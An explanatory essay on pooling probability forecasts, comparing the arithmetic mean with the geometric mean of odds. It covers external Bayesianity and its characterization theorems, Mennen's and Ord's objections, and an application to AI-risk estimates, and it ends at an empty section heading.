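# External Bayesianity and the case for pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of odds

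## What did Jaime Sevilla propose, and how does the method work?

Forecast pooling, or forecast aggregation, means combining different people's or models' probabilities for the same event into one. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a meteorologist who has to give the governor of Florida a single probability that a hurricane will hit Miami. Three weather models, which the meteorologist trusts equally, put the chance at 10%, 25% and 70%.

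The ordinary average of the three forecasts is 35%, the middle value is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds, a less familiar method, gives 31%. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 September 2021, the researcher Jaime Sevilla argued that the geometric mean of odds should be the default. The ordinary average was the common choice, but Sevilla thought there were both empirical and theoretical reasons to abandon it, especially when some of the forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

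### Odds, log odds and evidence

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3:1, or 3, and a probability of 10% to odds of 1:9, or about 0.11. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. Near 0% and 100%, a small change in probability can be a large proportional change in odds. A drop from 1% to 0.1% is less than one percentage point, but it reduces the odds roughly tenfold, from 1:99 to 1:999.

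Odds are also the scale on which learning from evidence is simplest. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, takes this form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happens (or the hypothesis is true) than if it does not. Likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Inductive Logic*), so the calculation uses nothing else about it. Neyman illustrates updating with a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that comes up positive ten times as often for those who have it as for those who don't. Before the test, the odds are 1:999. A positive result multiplies them by ten, to 10:999, which is a probability of just under 1%. A second positive test of the same strength, if its errors were independent of the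 first's, would multiply the odds by ten again and bring the probability to about 9%.

Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The log odds of an event are the logarithm of its odds, which is zero at a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below. Each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the log odds, so the change measures how strong the evidence was. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *odds technical explanation*, gives the example of a probability that rises from 1/3 to 4/5. The odds go from 1:2 to 4:1, a likelihood ratio of 8. The base-2 log odds go from −1 to +2, so the evidence had a strength of three bits.

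### The pooling rules

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean of probabilities, which statisticians call the linear pool. For n forecasts p₁ to pₙ:

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of them. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a time-weighted median of forecasts as the "Community Prediction" on a question, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

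For the geometric mean of odds, first convert every forecast to odds, o = p/(1 − p). Then multiply the odds together and take the n-th root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and convert the result back to a probability. In the hurricane case the odds are 1:9, 1:3 and 7:3. Their product is about 0.086, the cube root of that is 0.44, and 0.44/1.44 is 31%. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, one can reach the same answer by averaging the forecasters' log odds:

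pooled log odds = (log o₁ + log o₂ + … + log oₙ) / n

Neyman thinks this is perhaps the most natural way to see the method, because log odds are units of evidence. Suppose the forecasters start from the same probability and each learns something different. Their average log odds equal the starting log odds plus the average strength of their evidence. So the pooled forecast is what one person starting from that same probability would believe after seeing evidence of average strength.

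Both the arithmetic and the geometric rule can be weighted, for cases where some forecasters deserve more trust than others. One multiplies each forecast (or its log odds, for the geometric rule) by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1. The weighted geometric rule is called the logarithmic pool, and it extends to questions with more than two answers. In an example of Neyman's, one expert gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. Taking the geometric mean for each kind of weather and rescaling the results to sum to 100% produces 75%, 15% and 10%.

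The rescaling matters for yes/no questions too, and it confused Sevilla for a while. In an earlier LessWrong post, *Aggregating forecasts*, Sevilla treated the geometric mean of the odds and the geometric mean of the probabilities as rival candidates and saw no good reason to prefer either. A commenter, UnexpectedValues, showed that without rescaling, the geometric mean of the probabilities can give results that don't add up to 100%. If Alice puts the chance of rain at 80% and Bob puts it at 99%, the geometric mean is 89.0%. Their chances of no rain are 20% and 1%, which have a geometric mean of 4.5%, so the two results add up to only 93.5%. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* includes the rescaling in its definition for the same reason.

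Once the two figures sum to 1, the rivals turn out to be the same rule. Write G for the geometric mean of the probabilities of "yes" and H for the geometric mean of the probabilities of "no". Each forecaster's odds are "yes" over "no", so the geometric mean of the odds is G/H. Converting that back to a probability gives

(G/H) / (1 + G/H) = G / (G + H)

which is the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities, rescaled. For Alice and Bob it comes to 95.2%. Sevilla added a note to the earlier post accepting the point, and the September post recommended the geometric mean of odds outright.

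The two kinds of mean give similar results when forecasts are not close to 0% or 100%. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) pool 30% with 80% and get 55% from the arithmetic mean and 57% from the geometric mean of odds.

### The nuclear-war example

Sevilla's own worked case came from a 2019 estimate of the risk of nuclear war, which Luisa Rodriguez wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Rodriguez had four figures for the chance of a nuclear war in a given year:

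- 1.40%, from history: one wartime use of nuclear weapons in the 74 years since their invention.
- 2.21%, from a 2005 survey of experts whose median answer was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years.
- 0.39%, from a 2008 survey of experts on the chance of a nuclear war killing at least a million people by 2100.
- 0.40%, from professional forecasters at the company Good Judgment Inc., who in 2018 saw a 1% chance of a deadly nuclear attack by a state before 2021.

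Rodriguez took the arithmetic mean, which is 1.1%. According to a footnote, this was a shortcut because there was no time for formal Bayesian updating, which would have been better.

Expressed as odds, the four figures are about 1:70, 1:44, 1:255 and 1:249. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root gives about 1:118, or a probability of 0.84%, compared with a median of 0.90%. The two higher estimates dominate the arithmetic mean because they contribute 3.61 of the 4.40 percentage points in the sum. In the geometric mean of odds, the two lower estimates reduce the result about as much as the two higher ones raise it.

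### The case Sevilla made

Sevilla based his recommendation on accuracy, a formal property called external Bayesianity, and how the two means treat extreme forecasts. The main evidence for accuracy was a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, in which averaging log odds gave better forecasts of geopolitical events than averaging probabilities or taking the median.

The Brier score and the log score are two measures of which forecasts are better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over questions. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, also averaged over questions. Lower is better on both, but they treat confident mistakes differently. When a forecaster is wrong, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the Brier penalty only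 from 0.98 to 0.998, but raises the log penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. When the forecaster is right, as Metaculus points out, the same move improves the log score by only about 0.009.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In the example from *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), it snows on 90% of the days for which the forecast was 90%. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, use calibration and the Brier score to judge language models as forecasters. They sort the forecasts into ten probability bands and compare the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. They also warn that better calibration does not necessarily mean a better Brier score. A forecaster who says 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

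External Bayesianity is the requirement that pooling forecasts and then updating on shared evidence give the same result as updating first and pooling afterwards. Sevilla found it attractive because a group that meets this requirement looks from the outside like one person who follows Bayes' rule.

Sevilla's remaining argument concerns extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event a probability of 10%, while an insider with privileged information thinks it far less likely. Sevilla argued that it should matter whether the insider says 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, since the second figure implies much stronger evidence. The arithmetic mean barely changes, from 5.05% to 5.005%, whereas pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% and 0.33%. When the insider's odds shrink tenfold, the pooled odds shrink by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2, whatever the outsider's forecast.

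Sevilla acknowledged that this sensitivity would be unwelcome in some cases, but thought them uncommon and somewhat contrived. The forecasts might be noisy, so one might want to give outliers little weight, or a cautious decision-maker might want to defer to the least certain expert.

Of the three reasons for the method, Sevilla gave the most weight to the accuracy evidence. Sevilla considered external Bayesianity "suggestive" but weaker, because the arithmetic mean also has attractive formal properties and it was unclear which properties matter most. Sevilla still found external Bayesianity more compelling than the other properties discussed in the literature.

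In a note at the top of the post, Sevilla wrote that most researchers who had looked into the question seemed to Sevilla to prefer the geometric mean of odds, but that the post cited only one study with direct empirical evidence for the recommendation. Sevilla was more wary of extremizing, which means pushing the pooled forecast further from 50% by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1. Extremizing had improved accuracy in the 2014 study, but Sevilla had not yet read a fully convincing theoretical justification for it and worried that the gains came from choosing the factor to fit the data. Sevilla still closed the post with the blunt advice that anyone pooling forecasts should use the geometric mean of odds.

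Sevilla acknowledged that the choice between the two means often hardly matters. In Sevilla's simulation of 100,000 sets of ten forecasts, the pooled results typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points when individual forecasts were mostly between 10% and 90%. The gap could reach 18 points when forecasts ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%.

In the nuclear-war case the gap is about a quarter of a percentage point, although the odds differ by a factor of 1.3. Sevilla thought a difference like that would probably not matter in a cost-benefit analysis, where expected losses are proportional to the probability. He thought it would matter if someone updated the pooled figure on further evidence, which multiplies the odds. But this distinction is small for rare events, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal around 1%. Moving from 1.1% to 0.84% also cuts the expected loss from a nuclear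 war by about a quarter.

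## What is external Bayesianity, and which pooling rules have it?

The statistician Albert Madansky introduced the idea in *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a 1964 memorandum for the research organisation RAND, almost sixty years before Sevilla's post. Sevilla liked Madansky's starting point, an axiom of group rationality that requires the group to look like a single Bayesian to an outsider. Suppose a panel publishes a pooled forecast on Monday and new evidence becomes public on Tuesday. An outsider who applies Bayes' rule to Monday's forecast should get the same number as the panel does when it meets again.

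If the order of pooling and updating changes the result, the group has to decide which to do first, and members may try to exploit the choice. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, mention a 1968 illustration by Howard Raiffa in which people try to gain influence by insisting that the group count their opinions before the result of an experiment is known.

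### The definition and an example

Let n people have opinions f₁ to fₙ about an unknown quantity θ. Each opinion is a probability density, the continuous counterpart of a list of probabilities. (For a list of separate outcomes, the integrals below become sums.) A pooling rule T turns the n densities into one. Everyone then sees the same evidence and agrees on its likelihood function L(θ), which is how probable the evidence is for each possible value of θ. The rule is externally Bayesian if, for all opinions and all such evidence,

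T(L f₁/∫L f₁, …, L fₙ/∫L fₙ) = L T(f₁, …, fₙ) / ∫L T(f₁, …, fₙ)

On the left side of the equation, the members update before the group pools their opinions, and on the right side the group pools first and then updates. The condition assumes that the members agree on the likelihood L, though they may disagree about θ to any extent.

For a yes/no event, updating just multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio r. If T now stands for a rule that combines odds, the definition becomes

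T(r o₁, …, r oₙ) = r T(o₁, …, oₙ)

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 10% and 50%, then both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their initial odds are 1/9 and 1, and the geometric mean is 1/3, or 25%. Updating this pooled forecast multiplies its odds by 3, which gives odds of 1, or 50%. If the forecasters update before pooling, their odds become 1/3 and 3, or 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of those odds is also 1, so pooling before or after the update gives the same result.

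With the linear pool, the result depends on whether the forecasters pool or update first. The average of 10% and 50% is 30%, and evidence that triples the odds raises it to 56.25%. But if the forecasters update on that evidence first, their forecasts become 25% and 75%, which average to 50%.

The gap arises because pooling first shifts weight towards the forecaster who thought the evidence more likely. Suppose the evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if the event will happen and a 20% chance if it won't. The forecaster at 10% would have given the evidence a 24% chance of appearing, and the forecaster at 50% would have given it a 40% chance. Updating the linear pool gives the same answer as averaging the two updated forecasts with weights in the ratio 24:40, or 37.5% and 62.5%. Updating first and then averaging leaves the weights equal.

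### Why the weights must sum to 1

With weights w₁ to wₙ, the logarithmic pool's odds are o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ. Shared evidence multiplies everyone's odds by r, so it multiplies the pooled odds by

r^w₁ × … × r^wₙ = r^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

A single Bayesian's odds would change by a factor of r. The pooled odds change by the same factor for every r only if the weights sum to 1. If both forecasters in the example had a weight of 1, their pooled odds would rise from 1/9 to 1, a factor of 9, as though they had updated on the evidence twice. Extremizing also violates external Bayesianity, because it raises the sum of the weights above 1.

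Weights of 1 suit evidence that only one member has seen. If only one of two equally weighted forecasters learns something with a likelihood ratio of 3, the geometric mean of their odds rises by a factor of √3, but the odds of a Bayesian who knew everything the group knew would rise by a factor of 3. Dietrich proved in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019) that a rule which always passes on private evidence in full must give every member a weight of 1. Shared evidence, the only kind external Bayesianity covers, requires weights that sum to 1, so no rule can treat both kinds correctly in general.

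### Is the logarithmic pool the only such rule?

It is easy to check that a logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian if its weights are non-negative and sum to 1. It is harder to show that no other rule is, but Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved this "under certain regularity conditions".

Faria and Smith spell out the conditions. The unknown quantity must be continuous. The pooled density at a point may depend only on the densities that the members give to that same point, apart from the constant that makes the total equal 1. The formula also has to be the same at every point:

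T(f₁, …, fₙ)(θ) = P(f₁(θ), …, fₙ(θ)) / ∫P(f₁, …, fₙ)

Two years later, Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, loosened these requirements. The function P may now differ from point to point. The outcomes need not be continuous either, but it must be possible to divide them into at least four parts of non-negligible size. The rules that remain have the form

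T(f₁, …, fₙ)(θ) ∝ g(θ) × f₁(θ)^w₁ × … × fₙ(θ)^wₙ

where g is a fixed, positive, bounded function. It acts like a piece of evidence that the group adds every time it pools, whatever the members think. The weights must still sum to 1, but some may be negative.

Negative weights can pool forecasts to a value outside their range, even though the rule is still externally Bayesian. With weights of 2 and −1, for example, forecasts of 10% and 50% pool to 1.2%. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues point out in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) that negative weights can arise only for discrete outcomes. With densities, a negative power can make the total infinite, and then no constant can rescale it to 1. The function g also disappears from the formula if the group must hold any opinion that all its members share.

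The condition on what the pooled density may depend on excludes some externally Bayesian rules. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, describes one that uses one outcome as a reference and lets the experts' weights differ between outcomes, as long as they sum to 1 for each. In Neyman's example of the two weather experts, if cloud is the reference and the rule gives all the weight to the first expert on sun against cloud (60:36) and to the second on rain against cloud (20:5), the pooled forecast is 25% sun, 15% cloud and 60% rain. Shared evidence changes this forecast exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but few people would want a 60% chance of rain from experts who said 4% and 20%. Genest and colleagues also characterized the externally Bayesian rules without this condition, but according to Koliander and colleagues those rules have no simple structure.

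### How the proof works

The main steps are easy to follow in Dietrich's version of the theorem. It requires at least three outcomes and lets evidence rule some of them out completely. It also assumes that small changes in the members' opinions never make the group's opinion jump, and that if every member considers all outcomes equally likely, so does the group.

Take two outcomes, a and b, and suppose everyone learns that one of them has happened. Each member's probabilities for a and b go up, but their ratio stays the same. By external Bayesianity the group's ratio stays the same as well. All the other opinions have now disappeared, so the group's ratio of a to b can depend only on the members' ratios of a to b:

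group ratio = F(x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is member i's ratio

The assumption about equally likely outcomes ensures that F is the same function for every pair. Now bring in a third outcome, c. For each member, and for the group, the ratio of a to c is the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c. So F turns products into products:

F(x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ) = F(x₁, …, xₙ) × F(y₁, …, yₙ)

Taking logarithms turns this into Cauchy's functional equation, g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), whose only continuous solutions are weighted sums. The group's log ratio is therefore a weighted sum of the members' log ratios, which is the logarithmic pool. As before, evidence that changes the probability of a relative to b, without excluding either, forces the weights to sum to 1.

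The step with only two outcomes left lets Dietrich avoid assuming that the pooled value at a point depends only on opinions about that point. That step is unavailable under the older literature's restrictions, which rule out probabilities of zero and evidence that excludes any outcome. Dietrich notes that the theorem fails under these restrictions, because the weights can vary with the members' opinions in certain systematic ways.

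All of this also applies to uncertain evidence. A glimpse of a cloth in poor light, for example, may make green more likely without settling the colour. Jeffrey conditioning extends Bayes' rule to such cases. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, showed that a pooling rule for discrete outcomes is externally Bayesian exactly when it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning, provided one describes the evidence by how much it changes the odds. Describing it by the new probabilities would not work, because if everyone moves to 70% green, those who started at 20% have treated the glimpse as much stronger evidence than those who started at 60%.

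### The exception for yes/no questions

For a single yes/no event, some sensible rules other than the logarithmic pool are also externally Bayesian. The theorems don't cover this case because they need three or four outcomes. Here, a rule only has to multiply the pooled odds by r whenever every forecaster multiplies their odds by r.

The arithmetic mean of the odds (not of the probabilities) is externally Bayesian, since (r o₁ + … + r oₙ)/n is r times the original mean. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, it gives odds of 5/9, or 35.7%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the pooled odds to 5/3, or 62.5%, and averaging the updated odds of 1/3 and 3 also gives 5/3. But the result depends on whether the question asks if the event will happen or if it won't. The odds *against* the event are 9 and 1, which average to 5, giving an 83.3% chance that it won't happen and a 16.7% chance that it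 will, rather than 35.7%.

The median of an odd number of forecasts doesn't have that defect. Multiplying everyone's odds by r leaves their order unchanged, so the same forecaster stays in the middle. In Neyman's hurricane example, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the median from 25% to 50%. Updating the three forecasts first gives 25%, 50% and 87.5%, whose median is also 50%. Asking about "no hurricane" reverses the order but leaves the same forecaster in the middle. The median fails with an even number of forecasts. With two, for example, it is the same as the linear pool. Dropping the highest and lowest log odds and averaging the rest also passes.

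Further requirements can rule out some externally Bayesian rules. One family of rules raises each forecaster's odds to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. All are externally Bayesian for a yes/no event, and p = 1 is the arithmetic mean of odds. Only the limit as p approaches zero, the geometric mean, gives consistent answers for "yes" and "no". Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, report that in 1982 Robert Bordley derived a rule that multiplies odds, using a condition they regard as equivalent to external Bayesianity. Bordley also assumed, among other things, that the sources do not interact. The median violates that assumption, because whether one forecast affects it depends on the values of the others.

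With three outcomes, the medians of the experts' odds can be inconsistent. Suppose three experts give A, B and C relative odds of 4:2:1, 1:4:2 and 2:1:4. The median ratio of A to B is 2, and so is the median ratio of B to C, which would make A four times as likely as C. But the median ratio of A to C is 1/2, and no set of probabilities can satisfy all three. The requirement that these ratios be consistent leads to Cauchy's equation in Dietrich's proof.

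Many questions that people pool forecasts on are yes/no questions, including the one about nuclear war. For these, external Bayesianity is a reason to reject the arithmetic mean of probabilities, but it is no reason to prefer either the geometric mean of odds or the median over the other.

### The cost: merging outcomes

With three or more outcomes, an externally Bayesian group must give up marginalization, the property that merging outcomes (say, B and C into "not A") gives the same result before pooling as after. The linear pool has this property because it only adds probabilities, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Allard and colleagues list the logarithmic pool among the rules that lack this property.

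Alex Mennen made this the main objection to Sevilla's proposal in a LessWrong post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*. In Mennen's example, exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and three experts give these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If we treat "A or not A" as a separate question, the odds on A are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is about 0.48, which corresponds to a probability of 32.5%. By symmetry, B and C also get 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to 97.4%. If we instead pool the full distributions geometrically, each outcome gets 1/3. The arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 1/3 either way.

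A commenter suggested rescaling the three figures to sum to 1. Mennen replied that the forecast for A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C, and that asking could only raise it. Mennen is right, because the geometric mean of several sums is never smaller than the sum of the geometric means. Splitting "not A" into B and C before pooling therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

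The discrepancy can be much larger than in Mennen's example. Suppose two experts both give A 50%, but one gives B 49% and C 1%, while the other gives B 1% and C 49%. Pooling A as a yes/no question gives it 50%. Pooling all three outcomes together gives B and C a geometric mean of 7% each, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% raises A to 78%. The logarithmic pool can therefore change a probability that the experts agree on, unless they agree on the whole distribution.

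No reasonable rule satisfies both marginalization and external Bayesianity. Genest found that the two axioms together produce a consensus that ignores all but one of the opinions. Koliander and colleagues give the result for densities, where a rule that satisfies both always adopts the opinion of one fixed member. This happens because marginalization essentially requires a linear pool, a weighted average of probabilities, possibly with a fixed opinion of the group's own mixed in. As in the example with 10% and 50%, updating such an average shifts weight towards whoever expected the evidence more. To prevent that shift, a single member must have all the weight.

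Sevilla's reply to Mennen, in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, was that merging outcomes causes trouble for Bayesian updating itself. How likely the evidence is under "not A" is an average over B and C, weighted by their prior probabilities:

P(E | not A) = [P(B) P(E | B) + P(C) P(E | C)] / [P(B) + P(C)]

So people who agree completely about what the evidence shows for A, B and C can still disagree about what it shows for A against "not A". One commenter gave the example of a coin that might be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. If you think it is either fair or two-headed, seeing heads is evidence against its being fair. If you think it is either fair or two-tailed, seeing heads proves that it is fair. Sevilla was therefore not surprised that averaging log odds gives inconsistent results when one merges outcomes.

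The reply also shows a limit of external Bayesianity for yes/no questions. Experts 2 and 3 in Mennen's example both give A a probability of 25%. Suppose they see evidence that is twice as likely under B as under A or C. Expert 2, who favours B, drops to 16.7% for A, while Expert 3 only drops to 20%. They share the evidence and its likelihood function, but their odds on A change by different ratios, so the yes/no version of the property, which needs a common ratio r, doesn't apply. A group that has kept only its pooled probability for A can't tell how far to move it.

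Mennen concluded in the comments under Sevilla's post that the inconsistency comes entirely from the experts' disagreement about B and C, which the joint calculation takes into account and the yes/no calculation does not. Mennen had first considered a more charitable explanation, that averaging log odds tacitly assumes all outcomes start out equally likely, so that A starts at 1/2 in the yes/no calculation and at 1/3 in the joint one. To test this, Mennen pooled two densities for a continuous quantity x and then did the same for a rescaled quantity y = f(x). The two pools agreed, whereas a hidden assumption like this should have produced a mismatch, because a uniform starting point for x is generally not uniform for y.

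That diagnosis is right. If the experts agree on the ratio of B to C, the logarithmic pool gives A the same probability whether or not B and C are merged, however much the experts disagree about A. This also fits Sevilla's point, since evidence has the same strength against "not A" for everyone who shares that ratio. But neither explanation is enough to determine which figure to report when the experts disagree about the ratio. Sevilla admitted to being "quite confused" about what to recommend, beyond taking care when merging outcomes, and left open how finely to divide them. That choice changes the pooled probability by 28 percentage points for the two experts who both say 50%.

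## Should a pool of forecasters have this property?

An externally Bayesian group responds to shared evidence as one person following Bayes' rule would. In a comment under Sevilla's post, Alex Mennen called this property "actively undesirable" for a rule that treats all forecasters alike. Mennen argued that evidence about an event is also evidence about the people forecasting it. If one forecaster expected the evidence more than another, the group should trust that forecaster more from then on, which fixed weights don't allow.

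### Should evidence change the weights?

In the earlier example, the forecasters at 10% and 50% gave the evidence a 24% and a 40% chance of appearing, and updating their linear pool shifted the weights to 37.5% and 62.5%. If exactly one of them has the right model, and the group initially thinks each is equally likely to be right, Bayes' rule requires this shift, because the new weights are each forecaster's updated chance of being right. If the group also uses the new weights to average the updated forecasts of 25% and 75%, it gets 56.25% whether it pools or updates first.

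This works for any number of models. If wᵢ is the chance that model i is the right one, its weight after evidence E is proportional to wᵢ × Pᵢ(E). The model's updated forecast for event A is Pᵢ(A and E)/Pᵢ(E). Multiplying the two cancels Pᵢ(E), and the pooled forecast becomes

Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(A and E) / Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(E)

which is Bayes' rule applied to the original linear pool.

If we switch to the new weights, the geometric mean of odds is no longer externally Bayesian. With weights of 0.375 and 0.625, the updated odds of 1/3 and 3 pool to 3^0.25, or about 1.32, which is a probability of 56.8%. But an outsider who saw the earlier pooled forecast of 25% and updated it on the same evidence would get 50%. Dietrich and List (2014) note in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that an externally Bayesian group may use different weights for different sets of opinions, but not if shared evidence can turn one set into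 the other, which rules out the kind of learning Mennen wants.

Sevilla replied that pooling gives the group no new evidence about its experts. Mennen answered that this evidence comes from whatever the experts are updating on, and Mennen's answer is right in the case of rival models.

Sevilla had already made an exception for such models. In October 2021, before Mennen's objection, Sevilla published a list of exceptions to the September advice. It kept the geometric mean of odds as the default but recommended the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and Sevilla repeated that distinction in reply to Mennen. Sevilla's example was transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Someone might estimate its arrival date first on the assumption that it will come from methods like today's transformers (the design behind large language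 models), and then on the assumption that it will come from emulated brains. If only one of these routes can come first, and there are no others, probability theory fixes the answer:

P(event) = Σ P(event | route i) × P(route i)

Suppose the chance of transformative AI by some date is 40% on the first route and 2% on the second, and the first route has an 80% chance of being the right one. The overall chance is then 32.4%. A logarithmic pool with the same weights wrongly gives 24.9%.

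An all-considered view is different, because the forecaster has already weighed the competing assumptions and other people's arguments. Two such views are not rival hypotheses, one of which must be true, so it makes no sense to update the chance that either is "the right one". Sevilla preferred the geometric mean for pooling these views, though with low confidence.

This deals with the rival models but only part of Mennen's objection. Forecasters who repeatedly give high probabilities to what then happens deserve more trust, even if none of them is exactly right. A group can partly account for this by weighting members according to their record on past questions and keeping those weights fixed while a new question is open. It then stays externally Bayesian on that question, but doesn't adjust the weights for what the new evidence shows about its members.

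### Near-zero forecasts and decisions

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the geometric mean with an example in which you choose between a sure gain of 10 and a chance p of winning 500. Two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. If you pool their forecasts by the arithmetic mean, p is 5.05% and the gamble has an expected value of 25.25, so you should take it. If you pool them by the geometric mean of odds, p is about 1% and the expected value is about 5, so you should take the sure gain.

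If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%. Even a chance at a prize of 500,000 would then be worth only about 5. Ord found this "crazy", since one of the two experts still sees a 10% chance of winning. If the second expert says exactly zero, the pooled probability is also zero, and the chance is worth nothing however large the prize.

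Ord gave a similar example, in which two surveyors put the chance that a rented house collapses tonight at 50% and 0.00000000001%. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, replied that calibrated people almost never disagree this much. If they do, either one of them knows something decisive, like someone who has already seen how a coin landed, or something has gone badly wrong. He argued that someone willing to bet at such extreme odds would deserve a lot of weight. But he accepted that the arithmetic mean might be more robust with arbitrary experts, who can be catastrophically wrong.

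Ord answered that scientific experts often do give such numbers, because they report the result of a calculation without allowing for mistakes in it. If there is a 1% chance that the surveyor's calculation is flawed, and a 10% chance of collapse if it is, the surveyor should give a probability of at least 0.1%, which is ten billion times the stated figure.

An extreme forecast can also come from the forecaster's starting point rather than from strong evidence. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen imagines two experts predicting the exact sequence of the next 20 coin flips. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert's forecast for that sequence is less extreme, but only the second expert claims special knowledge. Pooling the two forecasts by the geometric mean of odds gives that sequence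 a probability of only 0.03%.

A commenter on the same post described a case that favours the geometric mean. The probability of an event starts at 50% and changes as news arrives, and each expert reports the probability as it stood at some random moment. Nobody knows whose information is most recent, but later forecasts tend to be more extreme, so extreme forecasts should get more weight. In the commenter's simulations, averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and Mennen agreed that the reasons were compelling.

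The numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish these situations. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket look worth buying. But the same ten numbers could be estimates of the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here the geometric mean of odds, about one in 20 million, is absurdly low.

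One of the exceptions Sevilla listed in October was for badly calibrated outliers. Sevilla advised removing them and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds, or using a rule such as the median if they can't be removed. This is sensible, but someone has to judge which forecasters are badly calibrated, and that judgement can matter more than the choice of formula.

### Should pooling depend on the decision?

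Ord also gave an example in which the arithmetic mean does badly. Two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, and the value of a decision depends on how long the institution will last. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, implies an expected lifespan of about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies roughly 100. Ord preferred to average the lifespans implied by the two forecasts, 10 years and 1,000 years, which gives 505 years. That corresponds to an annual chance of failure of 0.198%, lower than either mean. Ord concluded that the right way to combine forecasts depends on what they will be used for.

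Sevilla disagreed. Ideally, a pooled forecast is the probability of the event given everything the forecasters said:

P(event | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(event) × P(p₁, …, pₙ | event)

Prizes and lifespans do not appear in this formula. Computing it requires a model of how the forecasters make their forecasts, which is rarely available, so people use simple pooling rules as approximations. But Sevilla argued that the approximation should still be one's best guess at the same probability, whatever the decision.

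For a single event, Sevilla is right that the size of the prize can't change the probability of winning it. But if one of the two experts in Ord's gamble is right and nobody knows which, the best guess is 5.05%, not the geometric mean.

The institution is a different problem because it involves a new event every year. On the same assumption about the experts, its chance of failing in the first year is 5.05%, but each year it survives is evidence for the lower estimate. After 20 years, the chance that the pessimistic expert was right falls from 50% to 11%, and the chance of failure in the following year falls to 1.2%. No constant annual probability can describe this falling risk, so the group needs to keep both forecasts and update the weight it gives each.

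### What this does to forecasts about AI

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI can span orders of magnitude, so the choice of pooling rule can matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that three people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 18.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.6%. If the lowest forecaster says 0.001% instead, the arithmetic mean barely changes, to 18.3%, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 0.8%. Without that forecaster, the geometric mean of odds would be 18.7%. Including one confident sceptic can therefore change the geometric mean of odds by a factor of five or more.

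An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about uncertainty in AI-risk estimates used the geometric mean of odds, but originally called it only the "geometric mean". A reader named Ross objected with an example. You flip a fair coin, and the result determines whether you next flip a coin that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%. Another commenter pointed out that the geometric mean of *odds* gives the correct 50%.

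That only works because the two coins are equally biased in opposite directions. If the second coin lands heads 10% of the time, the true chance of heads is 54.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 76.8%. So if different estimates of AI risk represent different ways the world might be, the arithmetic mean is the right one, as it was for Sevilla's routes to transformative AI. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when each estimate is someone's overall judgement and the low ones rest on real evidence.

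### Shared and private evidence

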